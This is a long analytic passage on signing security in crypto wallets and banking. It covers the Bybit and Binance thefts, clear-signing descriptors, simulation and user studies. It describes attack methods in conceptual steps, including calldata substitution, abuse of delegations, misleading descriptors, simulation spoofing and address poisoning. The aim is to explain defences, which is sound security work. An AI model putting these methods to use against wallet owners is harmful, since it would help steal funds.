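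Other experts put part of the blame on Bybit. One of them, Fierman, said in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the hardware device. Rivas and colleagues agree that the signers trusted the website and did not check carefully what they signed.

They also criticise Bybit's choice of wallet. The company normally needed only to send ether and tokens, but it used a general-purpose wallet that could run any contract's code as its own. A simpler contract could have offered those transfers in a form that a hardware wallet could display. Trail of Bits adds that Bybit probably had no second way to verify a transaction and probably used ordinary work computers for signing. The article acknowledges that these are guesses from outside the company.

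The two sides are answering different questions. Sygnia investigated whose systems the thieves had entered, and they were clearly Safe's. The critics ask who could still have stopped the theft after that, and only Bybit could have, because it had chosen the wallet and the devices and decided how thoroughly its staff checked such a large transaction.

The three signers don't deserve all the blame for that. Their devices gave them bytes to approve, and approving such bytes was normal in the industry. Rivas and colleagues argue that companies should expect blind signing and design their systems accordingly. On that view, Bybit's mistake was mainly one of procedure, made long before the signers approved the transfer.

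### Which checks would have caught it

A signer could have detected the substitution, without understanding the calldata, by independently calculating the hash of the intended transfer and comparing it with the hash on the hardware wallet. The two would not have matched. Trail of Bits recommends calculating the hash on a separate secure computer and comparing every byte. A single signer who did this could have raised the alarm before the wallet had its three signatures.

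Reading the decoded transaction on the device would probably have worked too, but only for an attentive signer. A device that listed the fields would have shown a value of 0 where the signer expected a large sum of ether, an unfamiliar address in place of the hot wallet, and "operation" set to 1. A signer might have remembered that setting as normal, though, because Bybit had used it on 14 January in a genuine transfer of another token, mETH.

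Decoding the calldata as well could have made the transaction look more innocent. The device would have displayed something like "transfer 0 to bdd077f6…", which the thieves wanted a reader to believe. To show the real effect, it would have needed an accurate description of the thieves' contract. The industry has since promoted a standard for such descriptions, but thieves have no reason to supply accurate ones. A plain warning that an unknown contract was about to run as part of the wallet would have been more useful.

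A second interface that did not use Safe's website would have helped. Suppose two signers used the website and the third used a separate program on their own computer. If Safe's server held the intended transfer, the third signer would have seen that transfer and signed it. That signature would not have been valid for the thieves' transaction, leaving it one signature short. If the server held the substituted transaction, the program would have displayed the strange address and the value of 0. Either way, the thieves would have had to wait for another signer to use the altered page.

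Unlike comparing hashes, this works even if the third signer is careless. A second browser window or a new laptop would not have helped, since both would have loaded the altered file. The dedicated signing computers that Trail of Bits recommends defend well against malware on the signers' own machines, but Bybit's signers received the malicious code from the website they were supposed to use.

A rule against changes of control would have stopped this theft even after all three people had signed. Trail of Bits suggests either switching off the kind of call that "operation" 1 makes or making each signature valid only for one contract that the wallet may run in this way. Either rule would have made Bybit's wallet reject the transaction. The company would have needed a different method for its mETH transfers, which seems a minor inconvenience.

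The rule would not have prevented every theft through the altered page. The thieves could have left "operation" at 0 and changed only the recipient of the ether, which would have got them the amount of one transfer instead of the whole wallet. To prevent that, Bybit could have allowed the cold wallet to send money only to Bybit's hot wallet, or delayed large transfers so that staff had time to react. Trail of Bits recommends both.

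The wallet's contract has to enforce such a rule itself or require approval from a service that does before it pays. Rivas and colleagues propose an internal service that checks transactions against the company's policies, but if it only checked transactions that Bybit submitted, it would not have checked this one, because the thieves submitted it directly.

They also mention a way to protect the website itself. A page can specify the exact JavaScript file it expects, and the browser then refuses any other. This would have prevented the attack if the thieves could change only the JavaScript, but not if they could also change the page, because they could then have made it specify their own file.

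### How the Binance thieves reached the hot wallets

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. The money came from hot wallets, which exchanges use to pay customers' withdrawals. Customers expect to be paid quickly, so software authorises these payments without a person. The most important wallet in the theft, Binance 14, had processed more than 31 million transactions (Donnelly, 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*), too many for staff to have read them all.

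Binance published its account of the theft on 3 November. The theft began in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a fake version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, calls him Engineer A, as Binance does. The company noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the hackers had already learned what work he and his colleagues did.

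In September, someone posing as a project director contacted another employee, Engineer B, on a genuine job site. B had two interviews. Near the end of the second, the interviewer told him to download an "assignment" onto his work computer, and it installed malware that his security software did not detect.

On 20 October the hackers used B's computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it took over the computers of Engineer A and a third employee, Engineer C. On A's computer they found a credential that let its holder install programs on Binance's systems. On 29 October they logged in to C's computer, used A's credentials to install a program of their own, and started the attack.

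In the four minutes from 20:05 UTC, five Binance wallets sent the thieves 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency. Wallets on other blockchains also sent them money. These were ordinary payments with valid signatures.

Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the theft was not the result of "one mistake or one breach", as Greig reported in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026). North Korea denied responsibility.

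### Fifty signed delegations

Binance 14 held more than $2.5 billion in 64 different assets. To empty it, the thieves used a delegation instead of ordinary payments, which would have required a separate signature for each asset.

Since May 2025, a standard called EIP-7702 has let an ordinary Ethereum wallet sign a delegation, which tells the wallet to follow the code of a chosen smart contract. Delegation has legitimate uses, such as combining ten payments into one. But it grants far more power than the "approve" function, which lets someone withdraw one kind of token up to a stated amount. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* explains that the chosen contract can act as the account and reach everything the account controls.

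A delegation takes effect only if it contains the wallet's current transaction number. Binance 14 was constantly paying customers, so this number kept changing and the thieves could not predict it. They got Binance 14's signature on 50 delegations with consecutive numbers, from 18,914,775 to 18,914,824, and submitted them together at 20:20. One of them had the right number, so the thieves' contract took control of the wallet.

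Less than four minutes later, a single transaction sent the thieves about 167,000 ether and 63 other assets, worth $2.53 billion in total, and left 1 ether behind.

The delegation remained in force. A second account held the dollar token USDC, and its only rule was that Binance 14 could move the money. The thieves could now act as Binance 14, so they took 780 million USDC from that account and then another 43 million. Binance had to cancel the delegation with another signature from the same key, because a new key would not have removed it.

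Including the USDC, the thieves took about $3.35 billion through the delegation, more than half of everything they stole. They apparently took the rest through ordinary transfers. *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* (Tomlin, 2026) likewise describes a delegation for at least one address and ordinary transfers for others. One such transfer, of 28,000 ether from the wallet Binance 16, went out 24 seconds after the thieves emptied Binance 14.

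Companies that issue dollar tokens can freeze them, but nobody can freeze ether. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* estimates that about $2.7 billion of the stolen money was frozen.

### Stolen keys or a misused signing system

In the first hours, investigators disagreed about how the thieves had obtained the signatures. The security company Blockaid believed the thieves had a leaked copy of Binance 14's private key, according to FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026). With the key, they could have signed on their own computers.

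Azuma (2026), in *币安60亿美元惊天窃案流程全复盘*, argued that the thieves had made Binance's signing system sign for them rather than stealing its keys. Exchanges of Binance's size normally keep their keys in special hardware that signs on request but never reveals a key. In Azuma's view, thieves who had the key would not have needed to guess the transaction number 50 times. The thieves had also obtained signatures from many wallets on different blockchains almost simultaneously, which was easier to explain if they controlled the system that served all those wallets.

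The argument about the 50 delegations is not conclusive, because even a thief with a copy of the key would have had to predict a number that changed every few seconds. The wallets on different blockchains are better evidence. TRM Labs also suspected the signing system, and Heffernan (2026) reported in *Binance* on 30 October that the exchange had found no evidence of a leaked key.

Binance's later account fits the second explanation. Binance says the hackers used an engineer's credentials to install a malicious program on its systems, and it describes an "advanced transaction-authorisation method". Muncaster's summary of the account mentions stolen credentials but no stolen private key.

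### Signing away control

Bybit's signers read a false description of what they were signing. At Binance, the signing system produced a signature when the thieves' program requested one, without showing anyone a description, so a better screen would have made no difference. The blockchains verified the signatures, which were valid, but could not check whether Binance had intended the payments.

In both thefts, the signature that led to the largest loss gave the thieves control of a wallet, which they could then empty without another signature from its owner. That signature did not itself move any money, so the amount in a transaction is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Bybit's signers approved a transfer of 0 tokens, and the delegation from Binance 14 contained no amount. A fraud monitor that checked only for unusually large payments would have allowed both.

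Binance could not have asked a person to approve every withdrawal, but a hot wallet rarely needs to change who controls it. The exchange could have let software handle the payments and required several people to approve a delegation, or it could have prohibited delegations. The hardware that held the keys would have had to enforce this rule, because the thieves might have been able to switch it off in the software that sent requests to the hardware.

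Such a rule would still not have stopped the ordinary payments, which made up nearly half of the loss. To limit those, Binance would have needed a cap on how much each wallet could pay out in a given time, also enforced where the thieves could not reach it. Since the theft, Binance has rebuilt the affected wallet system and the AI tool, and says it has strengthened the risk controls on its wallets.

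## Clear signing: turning contract data into readable fields

Bybit's signers used hardware wallets that could not decode the call they approved. Clear signing gives a wallet the information it needs to decode a call. The developers of a smart contract, or anyone else who knows it well, write a file called a descriptor, which says in ordinary words what the contract's functions do and specifies how to display their inputs. The wallet combines the descriptor with the calldata and shows the result before the owner signs. Because the descriptor is separate from the contract, developers can add one for a contract already in use.

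Descriptors follow ERC-7730, the standard by Castillo and colleagues. It is still formally a draft, but wallets can already rely on its numbered versions, which never change after release.

### How a wallet uses a descriptor

A descriptor has three parts. "Context" lists the contracts the descriptor covers and their blockchains. "Metadata" contains background such as the project's name. "Display" gives each function a short statement of intent, such as "Swap", and sets the labels and formats for its inputs.

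When the owner is about to sign, the wallet goes through these steps:

1. It finds a descriptor whose context includes the contract in the transaction.
2. It hashes the name and input types of each function in the descriptor, and looks for a hash that starts with the same four bytes as the calldata.
3. It splits the rest of the calldata into the inputs of that function.
4. It converts each input as the descriptor specifies, for instance from a count of seconds into a date.
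5. It displays the intent and the labelled values.

If no function matches in the second step, the wallet should display a message such as "Unknown function" with the raw inputs. It must not use the instructions for a different function.

### A token swap from bytes to screen

The customer now wants to exchange 1,000 USDC for WETH, a token that represents one ether. The exchange, its "swap" function and the customer's address are invented, but the addresses of the two tokens are real. The calldata is 196 bytes long:

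```
5d3f81a6
00000000 00000000 00000000 a0b86991 c6218b36 c1d19d4a 2e9eb0ce 3606eb48
00000000 00000000 00000000 c02aaa39 b223fe8d 0a0e5c4f 27ead908 3c756cc2
00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 3b9aca00
00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 03782dac e9d90000
00000000 00000000 00000000 7c19e5d2 40b8a36f 91ce07d4 5b2a8f63 e80d914b
00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 663b3808
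```

The first line selects the function, and each of the others contains one input. The table follows the six inputs to the screen.

| Input | Value in the calldata | Instruction in the descriptor | What the device displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| tokenIn | a0b86991…3606eb48 | Use as the token for amountIn | (part of the next amount) |
| amountIn | 3b9aca00 | "Send", a token amount | Send: 1,000 USDC |
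| tokenOut | c02aaa39…3c756cc2 | Use as the token for amountOutMinimum | (part of the next amount) |
| amountOutMinimum | 3782dace9d90000 | "Receive at least", a token amount | Receive at least: 0.25 WETH |
| recipient | 7c19e5d2…e80d914b | "Recipient", an address | Recipient: 7c19e5d2…e80d914b |
| deadline | 663b3808 | "Valid until", a date | Valid until: 8 May 2024, 08:30 |

The amount to send, 3b9aca00, is hexadecimal for 1,000,000,000. The descriptor links this amount to the token address in the input "tokenIn". The wallet looks up that address, finds that the token is USDC, which has six decimal places, and divides the amount by a million. WETH has 18 decimal places, so the wallet divides the other amount by 10^18. If the wallet does not recognise a token, it should display the undivided number and the warning "Unknown token".

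The descriptor can also contain a sentence template, such as "Swap {amountIn} for at least {amountOutMinimum}". The wallet fills in the formatted values and displays "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH". This suits a small screen, but the sentence leaves out the recipient. If malware had replaced the customer's address with a stranger's, the customer could see the change only in the list of fields. The standard allows a wallet to show the sentence alone, although it recommends also showing the separate values or making them easy to access.

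A call inside another call needs its own descriptor. When a company pays Anna from its Safe wallet, the transfer is in the "data" field of a message to Safe. A descriptor for Safe can mark that field as an embedded call, so the signer's wallet looks for a second descriptor, for the USDC contract. If it does not find one, it may show only the receiving contract and a hash of the inner call.

### Misleading descriptors

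The customer's signature covers the calldata but not the descriptor, so a device can decode and sign the right bytes while displaying a false or incomplete account of them. The customer has to trust whoever wrote, reviewed and delivered the descriptor. A hardware wallet may receive it through an infected computer, so the standard requires wallets to make sure nobody can alter it on the way.

The simplest way to deceive a wallet's owner is to hide an input. A descriptor can tell the wallet never to display certain inputs, which makes sense for technical values that mean nothing to the owner. But if the exchange's descriptor hid "recipient", malware could put a thief's address there, and the customer would see only the correct tokens, amounts and deadline.

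A descriptor can also replace a number with words. An owner who calls "approve" often permits withdrawals up to the largest number the field can hold, which has 78 digits. The standard lets the descriptor set a threshold above which the wallet displays a message instead, such as "Unlimited". A dishonest author could set the threshold to the smallest possible amount and the message to "1", so that a permission to take all of the owner's USDC would appear as "1 USDC".

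The context limits what such an author can do, because a descriptor applies only to the contracts it lists. A thief can write a contract and describe its main function as "Claim reward", but an ordinary call to it cannot take the customer's USDC unless the customer has already given permission through the USDC contract, which has a descriptor of its own. To disguise that permission, the thief would have to get wallets to accept a false descriptor for USDC. (Bybit's wallet lacked this protection because it ran the thieves' contract as its own code.)

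Accurate descriptors can mislead too, if the wallet gets names from an unreliable source. Castillo and colleagues describe a worthless token whose contract gives its symbol as USDT, the symbol of a well-known dollar token. They also warn that a name can change the meaning of a sentence. A thief could name a token "USDC to Anna", so that the template "Send {value} to {to}" would display as "Send 100 USDC to Anna to 99e1…", with the real recipient at the end, possibly off the edge of the screen. They recommend that wallets keep lists of well-known tokens and show full addresses alongside names.

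Mistakes are also easy to make. One example in the standard displays 1,000,000 units of the dollar token DAI as "1 DAI", as if DAI had six decimal places. It has 18, so the real amount is a trillionth of a DAI. Trail of Bits's instructions for writing a descriptor include a swap of up to 800 DAI for 800 USDC, but list the two tokens in the wrong order. With that data, the device would display the amount to send as up to 800 trillion USDC. An owner would notice that, but probably not an error of a few per cent in a fee.

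### The registry and its reviewers

Wallets can get descriptors from a public registry on GitHub. Ledger ran the registry in 2025, and its security team checked within a few days that each submission hid nothing important and used no misleading terms. According to Trail of Bits, the team approved only descriptors that passed, so an owner who trusted Ledger's device could also trust the descriptors.

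The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, now hosts the registry. *Implement ERC-7730*, the project's guide for developers, describes the usual process for adding a file. An author submits the file with examples of how its contents appear in a wallet. Software checks that the format is correct, that the contract exists and that the functions in the file match those in the contract. Maintainers then read the labels and statements of intent, and outside reviewers may publish their own findings.

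Despite these checks, the guide warns that the registry can contain malicious descriptors "by design" and that each wallet must decide which ones to display. Sourcify, which checks and publishes the source code of smart contracts, contributes to the project. Its *Introduction to ERC-7730* explains that the registry is to become more permissive, so being listed will not mean that a descriptor is safe.

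If the registry does not confirm that descriptors are correct, someone else has to. A second draft standard, *ERC-8176*, lets auditors, wallet makers and others do this by publishing signed statements, called attestations. In the first version, each reviewer signed a hash of the file without its existing signatures, so that new signatures would not invalidate earlier ones. In the current version, reviewers publish attestations through the Ethereum Attestation Service, which also lets them withdraw those attestations.

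The signature prevents anyone from changing the file after the review, but a wallet still has to decide whose attestations to accept and how many to require. Developers discussing *ERC-8176* pointed out that a contract's author can attest to their own descriptor, which proves where the file came from but doesn't provide an independent check. They also noted that two trusted reviewers can attest to different descriptors for the same contract. One participant suggested that wallets label a file "published by the project" if nobody else has checked it, and reserve "verified" for independent reviews.

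A more serious problem is that the owners of some contracts can replace the code after the review while keeping the same address. A reviewer might correctly attest that "swap" sends the WETH to the recipient, and a month later new code might send it elsewhere. The descriptor would still match the address and the function. One developer objected that reviewers would have to watch every such contract indefinitely and withdraw their attestations in time. He proposed that the descriptor state where on the blockchain a wallet can check whether the code has changed. The wallet could then check at the moment of signing, instead of relying on reviewers to keep watch, although a device without an internet connection would need someone to supply the result.

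Nobody has arranged to pay the reviewers, either. Four Pillars, a crypto research company, points out that the Ethereum Foundation's $1 million programme of audit grants covers audits of services but not of their descriptors. Security companies that review descriptors without pay may not keep up as the registry grows.

### From Ledger's plugins to version 2

In 2021 Ledger introduced plugins, dedicated apps that many developers found too costly to build and maintain. Ledger's *The Evolution of Clear Signing* (2026) recounts how the company later replaced them with a single program on the device that could read descriptions of many contracts. Ledger launched Clear Signing as an open-source project in 2023, and the first draft of ERC-7730 followed in February 2024.

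Version 1 was closely tied to Ledger's own products. It also handled some common contract designs poorly, and certain investment contracts needed dozens of nearly identical descriptors. Other wallet makers, security companies and the Ethereum Foundation helped write version 2, which appeared in April 2026. It added the sentences with gaps, support for tokens on other blockchains and a way to handle encrypted amounts. Not every hardware wallet supports all these features, so a descriptor that uses the newest ones may not work on an older device.

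On 12 May 2026, Ledger handed over responsibility for Clear Signing to the Ethereum Foundation. Writing on the foundation's behalf in *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) announced that it would act as a neutral steward and adopted "What You See Is What You Sign" as the goal. According to Four Pillars, neutrality mattered commercially because Ledger's competitors did not want the text on their screens to depend on a directory that Ledger controlled. The files are now public, and anyone can run their own copy of the registry.

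Trezor, the best-known of those competitors, had planned full support for the second quarter of 2026 but did not announce it until late August at the earliest. The feature works on four models, the Safe 7, Safe 5, Safe 3 and Model T, but not on the older Model One. Owners need to update the device's software but do not have to change any settings.

A Ledger device may not display the readable version of a transaction even if the neutral registry has a descriptor for it. According to Ledger, if the owner starts the transaction in another company's wallet app, the device displays the readable version only if that company has an agreement with Ledger. Ledger's *How to integrate Clear Signing into your wallet* adds that an app without a Ledger-issued token may get only basic support, and some of its transactions may fall back to blind signing. Two owners with the same device can therefore see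 different screens for the same transaction, depending on which wallet app they use.

On 7 May 2026, the registry contained 346 descriptors from 44 protocols (services built from smart contracts), according to Four Pillars, which considers 44 a small fraction of the protocols in active use. One descriptor can cover many copies of a contract, so comparing the 346 descriptors with the more than 28 million contracts for which Sourcify has source code exaggerates the gap. The registry includes some of the busiest services, such as the exchange Uniswap, the lender Aave and the companies behind USDT and USDC. An owner who uses only these may rarely see an unreadable transaction.

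For the remaining protocols, developers have to volunteer to write descriptors. This takes time, and they have to revise a descriptor whenever they change the contract. In return they gain the trust of users who prefer readable transactions, but that trust matters less to a small service whose users are used to signing unreadable ones.

### The warning when there is no descriptor

If a device finds no usable descriptor, it falls back to blind signing. Trezor displays its standard warning and lets the owner continue. Ledger advises app developers to show a clear warning too.

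This warning becomes less useful the more often the owner sees it. An owner who signs 20 contract calls a month, three quarters of them with descriptors, will see about 60 warnings a year, perhaps all for honest services. If a thief then sends the owner to a malicious contract that has no descriptor, the device displays the same warning again. By then the owner has learned that ignoring it has no bad consequences, and that refusing means giving up the transaction. If descriptors covered 99% of the calls, the owner would see only two or three warnings a year, and each would be a better reason to stop.

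The fallback also gives thieves an easy way around the reviewers. They can persuade the owner to accept a transaction that has no descriptor, instead of having to place a false one in the registry.

WalletConnect, a company that connects wallets with online services, argues that clear signing will have succeeded when wallets no longer offer blind signing. Thieves could then no longer exploit blind signing, but owners could use only contracts with accepted descriptors. The draft standard *ERC-8283* warns that the registry could become a "bottlenecked whitelist", in which new services must wait for approval before anyone can use them. It proposes a registry on the blockchain to which anyone can add descriptors, with wallets relying on attestations to choose among them. New services might then have to wait for reviewers instead of the registry's maintainers, since they would still need an attestation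 that wallets accept.

As a compromise, wallets could keep blind signing but make it harder to do by habit. A wallet could allow it only for contracts the owner has already listed, or only from an account that holds little money. The owner could still try new services, and a thief would have to do more than get the owner to dismiss a familiar warning.

### Transaction simulation

Many wallets and security tools can also simulate a transaction by running it on a copy of the blockchain's current data. For the customer's swap, the predicted change in balances might be "−1,000 USDC, +0.26 WETH".

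Simulating a transaction requires no descriptor and does not depend on the contract author's honesty. Suppose a customer once permitted a contract to withdraw USDC, and the contract's owners now offer a function described as "Claim reward" that takes 1,000 USDC from the customer. The descriptor would display a reward, but the simulation would display the loss. A simulation that reports only balances would still miss a change in who controls the wallet. The transaction that Bybit's signers approved moved no money, so such a simulation would have shown no change.

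Malware can also give the simulator the wrong transaction. Before the 2024 theft from the lending service Radiant Capital, its developers used the simulation tool Tenderly. Both Tenderly and Safe's website showed a normal transaction. According to Four Pillars, malware on a developer's computer had intercepted the data and sent the hardware wallets a different transaction, a call to "transferOwnership" that gave the attackers control of Radiant's contracts. The simulation was probably accurate for the transaction Tenderly received. The hardware wallets, made by Ledger, received the real transaction but could not decode it.

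Even if the simulator has the right transaction, the result can change before the blockchain carries it out. Thieves exploit this delay in an attack called simulation spoofing:

1. The thief writes a contract that pays the caller ether if a stored setting is on and keeps the caller's money if it is off.
2. The thief turns the setting on, and the victim's wallet predicts a gain.
3. Just before the victim signs, the thief turns the setting off.
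4. The victim signs the transaction that the wallet simulated, but the contract now takes the money.

The arguments of a transaction do not change in this way. In the customer's swap, 0.26 WETH is a prediction, while the 0.25 WETH in the calldata is a minimum, and an honest exchange cancels the swap if the customer would receive less. The descriptor is therefore more reliable for an honest contract, but the simulation can reveal a dishonest one. Ledger's touchscreen devices combine clear signing with a separate service that looks for suspicious patterns and warns the owner.

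The blockchain itself could also check the outcome. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a transaction carry a test that runs after everything else. The customer's wallet could require that the USDC balance fall by no more than 1,000 and the WETH balance rise by at least 0.25. If the test fails, Ethereum undoes the swap, but the customer still pays the fee. This would defeat simulation spoofing because the test checks what the transaction actually did.

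The wallet would have to write a test that checks more than the two balances, because a malicious contract could leave those unchanged and take another token. It would also have to set the limits when the customer signs, because a test that looked up the market price afterwards might use a price that the same transaction had manipulated. The proposal is a draft and can't take effect until another change to Ethereum is adopted. The Ethereum Foundation said in October 2026 that it was exploring such tests alongside clear signing.

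### Accurate fields and later harm

An owner can still approve a bad transaction when the descriptor is correct. "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.0001 WETH" is clear and accurate, but the transaction allows the exchange to give almost nothing in return. The device does not compare the minimum with the market price, so the owner has to know roughly what the tokens are worth. The text is always in English, because the standard does not yet provide for translations. And as Trail of Bits notes, an owner who fully understands a transaction can still lose money through a flaw in the contract.

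A software wallet that runs in a browser can use the same descriptors as a hardware wallet, but malware that controls the computer can change what the wallet displays. Four Pillars concludes that readable text makes a software wallet easier to use but does not protect the owner as well as a separate screen does.

Some of the most damaging signatures have no immediate effect. By signing a "permit" message, an owner can let someone else withdraw tokens, and the owner doesn't have to send a transaction or pay a fee to do so. Thieves present the message as a login request, collect the signature and use it when they like. The security company Scam Sniffer, cited by Four Pillars, counted 106,106 victims of wallet-draining fraud in 2025 and losses of about $84 million. Permit messages accounted for 38% of the losses in the 11 largest cases, including one theft of about $6.5 million.

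A descriptor would help here, because the device could display "Approve 99e1… to spend up to 5,000 USDC until 8 May" instead of what looked like a login. But the owner would still have to judge whether that address might misuse the permission before then. A simulation would show no change in the balances. The test proposed in EIP-7906 could not stop the later theft either, because the thief withdraws the money in their own transaction and the test applies only to the transaction that carries it, as Forshtat and colleagues point out.

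Thieves can also hide a permission in a batch of actions, because a wallet with a delegation can carry out several at once. In August 2025 they took about $2.54 million through such batches. ERC-7730 lets wallets join the descriptions of a batch's actions with "and", so one sentence can cover both the swap and the exchange's permission to withdraw the customer's USDC. Wallets may shorten a long description and let the owner expand it. If the dangerous permission is the ninth of ten actions, a shortened description may hide it until the owner opens the full list.

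## Whether people read and understand what they are shown

An accurate display prevents a theft only if the person compares it with what they meant to approve. Researchers have measured how well people do this, mostly in experiments with made-up payments. Crypto thefts also provide evidence, on a much larger scale and with real money, because thieves create addresses that resemble the ones their victims already use.

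### Experiments with altered details

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, tested how well customers check the payment details that a bank texts to them. Participants played customers of a simulated online bank, according to Innovations Report's *Human error puts online banking security at risk*. They confirmed each payment with a code from the text message. In some payments the researchers changed the account number, as malware would, and the text message showed the changed number.

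When the researchers changed at least half of the eight digits, 21% of the attacks succeeded. When they changed only one digit, 61% did.

The larger change is the more realistic attack on a bank customer. A thief needs an account he controls, and because the bank assigns the account number, he is unlikely to have one that differs from Anna's by a single digit.

The participants had none of their own money at stake, which may have made them careless. But they met an altered number within a short test, while real customers may compare account numbers for years without coming across a wrong one, and so may be less alert. In their later paper on display security, Alzomai and colleagues expect the longer IBANs to make checking even harder. So it is unclear whether real customers would do better or worse than 21%.

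*IntegriScreen* (2020) reports a better result for a system in which a phone's camera watches the computer screen while the customer fills in a form. Participants typed test data into ten banking forms, each with an IBAN, a name, an amount and a reference. The computer tried 56 times to alter these entries, and participants detected 51 of the attempts (91%), although nobody had told them what attacks to expect. However, the phone warned them about some of the changes, and others affected the field they were typing in, so the result is weak evidence of how well people check a finished payment without help.

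People seem to stop looking once they have decided to confirm. *Hacking in the Blind* (2016) describes an online experiment with the controls of safety-critical equipment, in which an attack changed a setting just as the participant confirmed it. Between 90% and 96% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the type of control and the speed of the change. None of the participants who commented on the changes attributed them to an attack. The researchers concluded that people are used to faulty software.

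Participants did much better when they had to compare two short numbers. In a small study, *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms* (2015), a banking app displayed a PIN that was supposed to match one in a letter from the bank. Every participant in the group noticed and stopped when the two differed, but the attack went undetected when the app displayed no PIN.

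Other research suggests that people easily overlook what is missing. Some banks display a picture the customer has chosen, so that its absence will expose a fake website. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images* cites an earlier experiment in which 92% of participants logged in to their bank account without the picture. In another experiment, on a website for handing in coursework, 60% noticed that the picture was missing and refused to log in. These results make chipTAN's collective transfers look even riskier, because the device left out the payees and the customer had to notice the omission.

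Customers also have to know which part of the screen to trust. *Who am I Talking to?* (2026) asked more than 7,000 people whether elements on a screen came from the operating system, an app, the browser or a website. They were right only 55% of the time on desktop computers and 53% on phones. A bank that shows payment details in a protected window on the customer's phone can't assume the customer will recognise the window.

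### Security proofs and the careful customer

In *SecurePay*, Konoth, Fischer and colleagues (2020) designed a window that shows the bank's summary of a payment even if malware controls the rest of the phone. An isolated part of the phone's processor decrypts and displays the summary. The researchers tested the system's speed and built it into ten apps, but did not test whether people read the summary.

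Researchers used a computer program to prove that no payment can go through unless the account's owner started it. The proof assumes that customers confirm a payment only if the displayed details are identical to the ones they entered. The 21% who missed a changed account number did not meet this assumption.

The window also shows a secret picture or word so the customer can tell it from an imitation. This matters most when the customer registers the phone, because the bank then scans a public key from the phone's screen. If malware displayed a criminal's key and the customer didn't notice that the secret was missing, the criminal could decrypt the codes the bank sent later.

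*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) proposes a scheme in which the customer starts a payment on a computer and confirms it on a phone, and compares this with five others, including card readers, photoTAN and SecurePay. All six schemes protect against malware on the computer only if the customer compares the payment details before confirming.

The paper cites Haupert and Gabert's *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?* (2019) as evidence that users do not always check properly. It recommends its own scheme mainly for security-conscious people and advises services to ask for confirmation only for important actions, because too many requests wear users out.

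### Look-alike crypto addresses

A thief who steals a bank transfer has to use an account number that a bank has assigned. A crypto thief can generate billions of addresses and keep the one that looks most like Anna's. The attack is called address poisoning, and it works like this:

1. The thief watches the public blockchain and sees the customer pay Anna.
2. The thief's computer generates addresses until one begins and ends with the same characters as hers.
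3. The thief sends the customer a tiny payment from that address. Alternatively, the thief records a transfer of zero tokens from the customer to the address, which popular token contracts let anyone do.
4. The look-alike appears in the customer's list of recent transactions, and the customer copies it for the next payment to Anna.

Here is Anna's invented address, with a look-alike below it:

```
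4f2a91c07b3e5d6880a1c2e49f7705b6d3e81a2c
4f2ae83d15c6097fb2d41ea8360c9b57f1041a2c
```

Many wallets shorten addresses to save space, and *There Will Be Spam* (2026) notes that users often rely on only the beginning and end. A wallet that displays four characters from each end would show two different addresses as 4f2a…1a2c if they shared those eight characters. Finding an address that matches all eight takes about 4.3 billion (16^8) attempts on average, and each further character makes the search 16 times longer.

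*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found 270 million poisoning attempts against 17 million addresses on Ethereum and a similar blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, from July 2022 to June 2024. The thieves succeeded 6,633 times and took at least $83.8 million. The true total is higher, because the study counted only losses in a few dollar-pegged tokens, which excluded a well-known theft of about $68 million in another token. A separate study, *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack*, confirmed losses of about $90 million from more than 1,800 addresses on Ethereum alone.

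People were not always careful when a lot of money was at stake. The 30 largest thefts accounted for two-thirds of the losses that Tsuchiya and colleagues counted on Ethereum. One victim sent almost $2 million to a look-alike address and then another $2 million within about two minutes.

Only one attempt in about 40,000 succeeded, but that rate doesn't show how often people spot a look-alike, because many targets may never have paid that recipient again or may have taken the address from somewhere else. Tsuchiya and colleagues found that, among competing look-alikes, victims were more likely to pick one that matched more characters of the real address. This suggests that many people check some of the characters but too few to catch the difference.

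*Address Poisoning*, by the security company Blockaid, reports 65.4 million attempts since January 2025 and about 316,000 successes, or one in 200. That is roughly 200 times the success rate that Tsuchiya and colleagues found, too large a gap for both to be counting the same thing. Tsuchiya and colleagues' figure is safer to rely on because they published their method and tested it against another team's data. Blockaid also points out that an Ethereum upgrade in December 2025 cut fees to about a sixth of their previous level, which makes mass attempts cheaper.

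Whether a hardware wallet helps depends on where the wrong address came from. In *EthClipper*, Ivanov and Yan (2021) built malware that waits for the owner to copy an address and replaces it with a similar one belonging to the thief. They estimated that ordinary computers could build a collection of addresses large enough to give an even chance of matching a quarter of the characters. The wallet's screen displays the thief's address, so an owner who compares all 40 characters with the intended recipient's address will notice the change, but Ivanov and Yan say many owners check only a few.

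In address poisoning, the customer has already copied the thief's address from the transaction history. If they compare the address on the wallet's screen with that history, all 40 characters match. They need to compare it with a source the thief could not write to, such as a contact they saved earlier or a message from Anna.

Checking four characters from the middle against a reliable copy of the address would be better than checking four from each end. The thief used computing power to match the ends, so the chance that four particular middle characters also match is about one in 65,000.

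Typing the address by hand is risky too. Tsuchiya and colleagues also found 681 payments, worth $5.5 million, that apparently went to mistyped addresses.

### When the customer reads the payment correctly

A thief who can't alter a payment unnoticed can try to trick the customer into approving a fraudulent one. Klein (2012) describes how the Tatanga Trojan did this to customers of several German banks. It displayed a message saying the bank was checking whether they could receive codes on their phones, while it started a real transfer to a money mule. The bank then texted a code for that transfer, and a customer who believed the Trojan's message would treat the code as part of the check.

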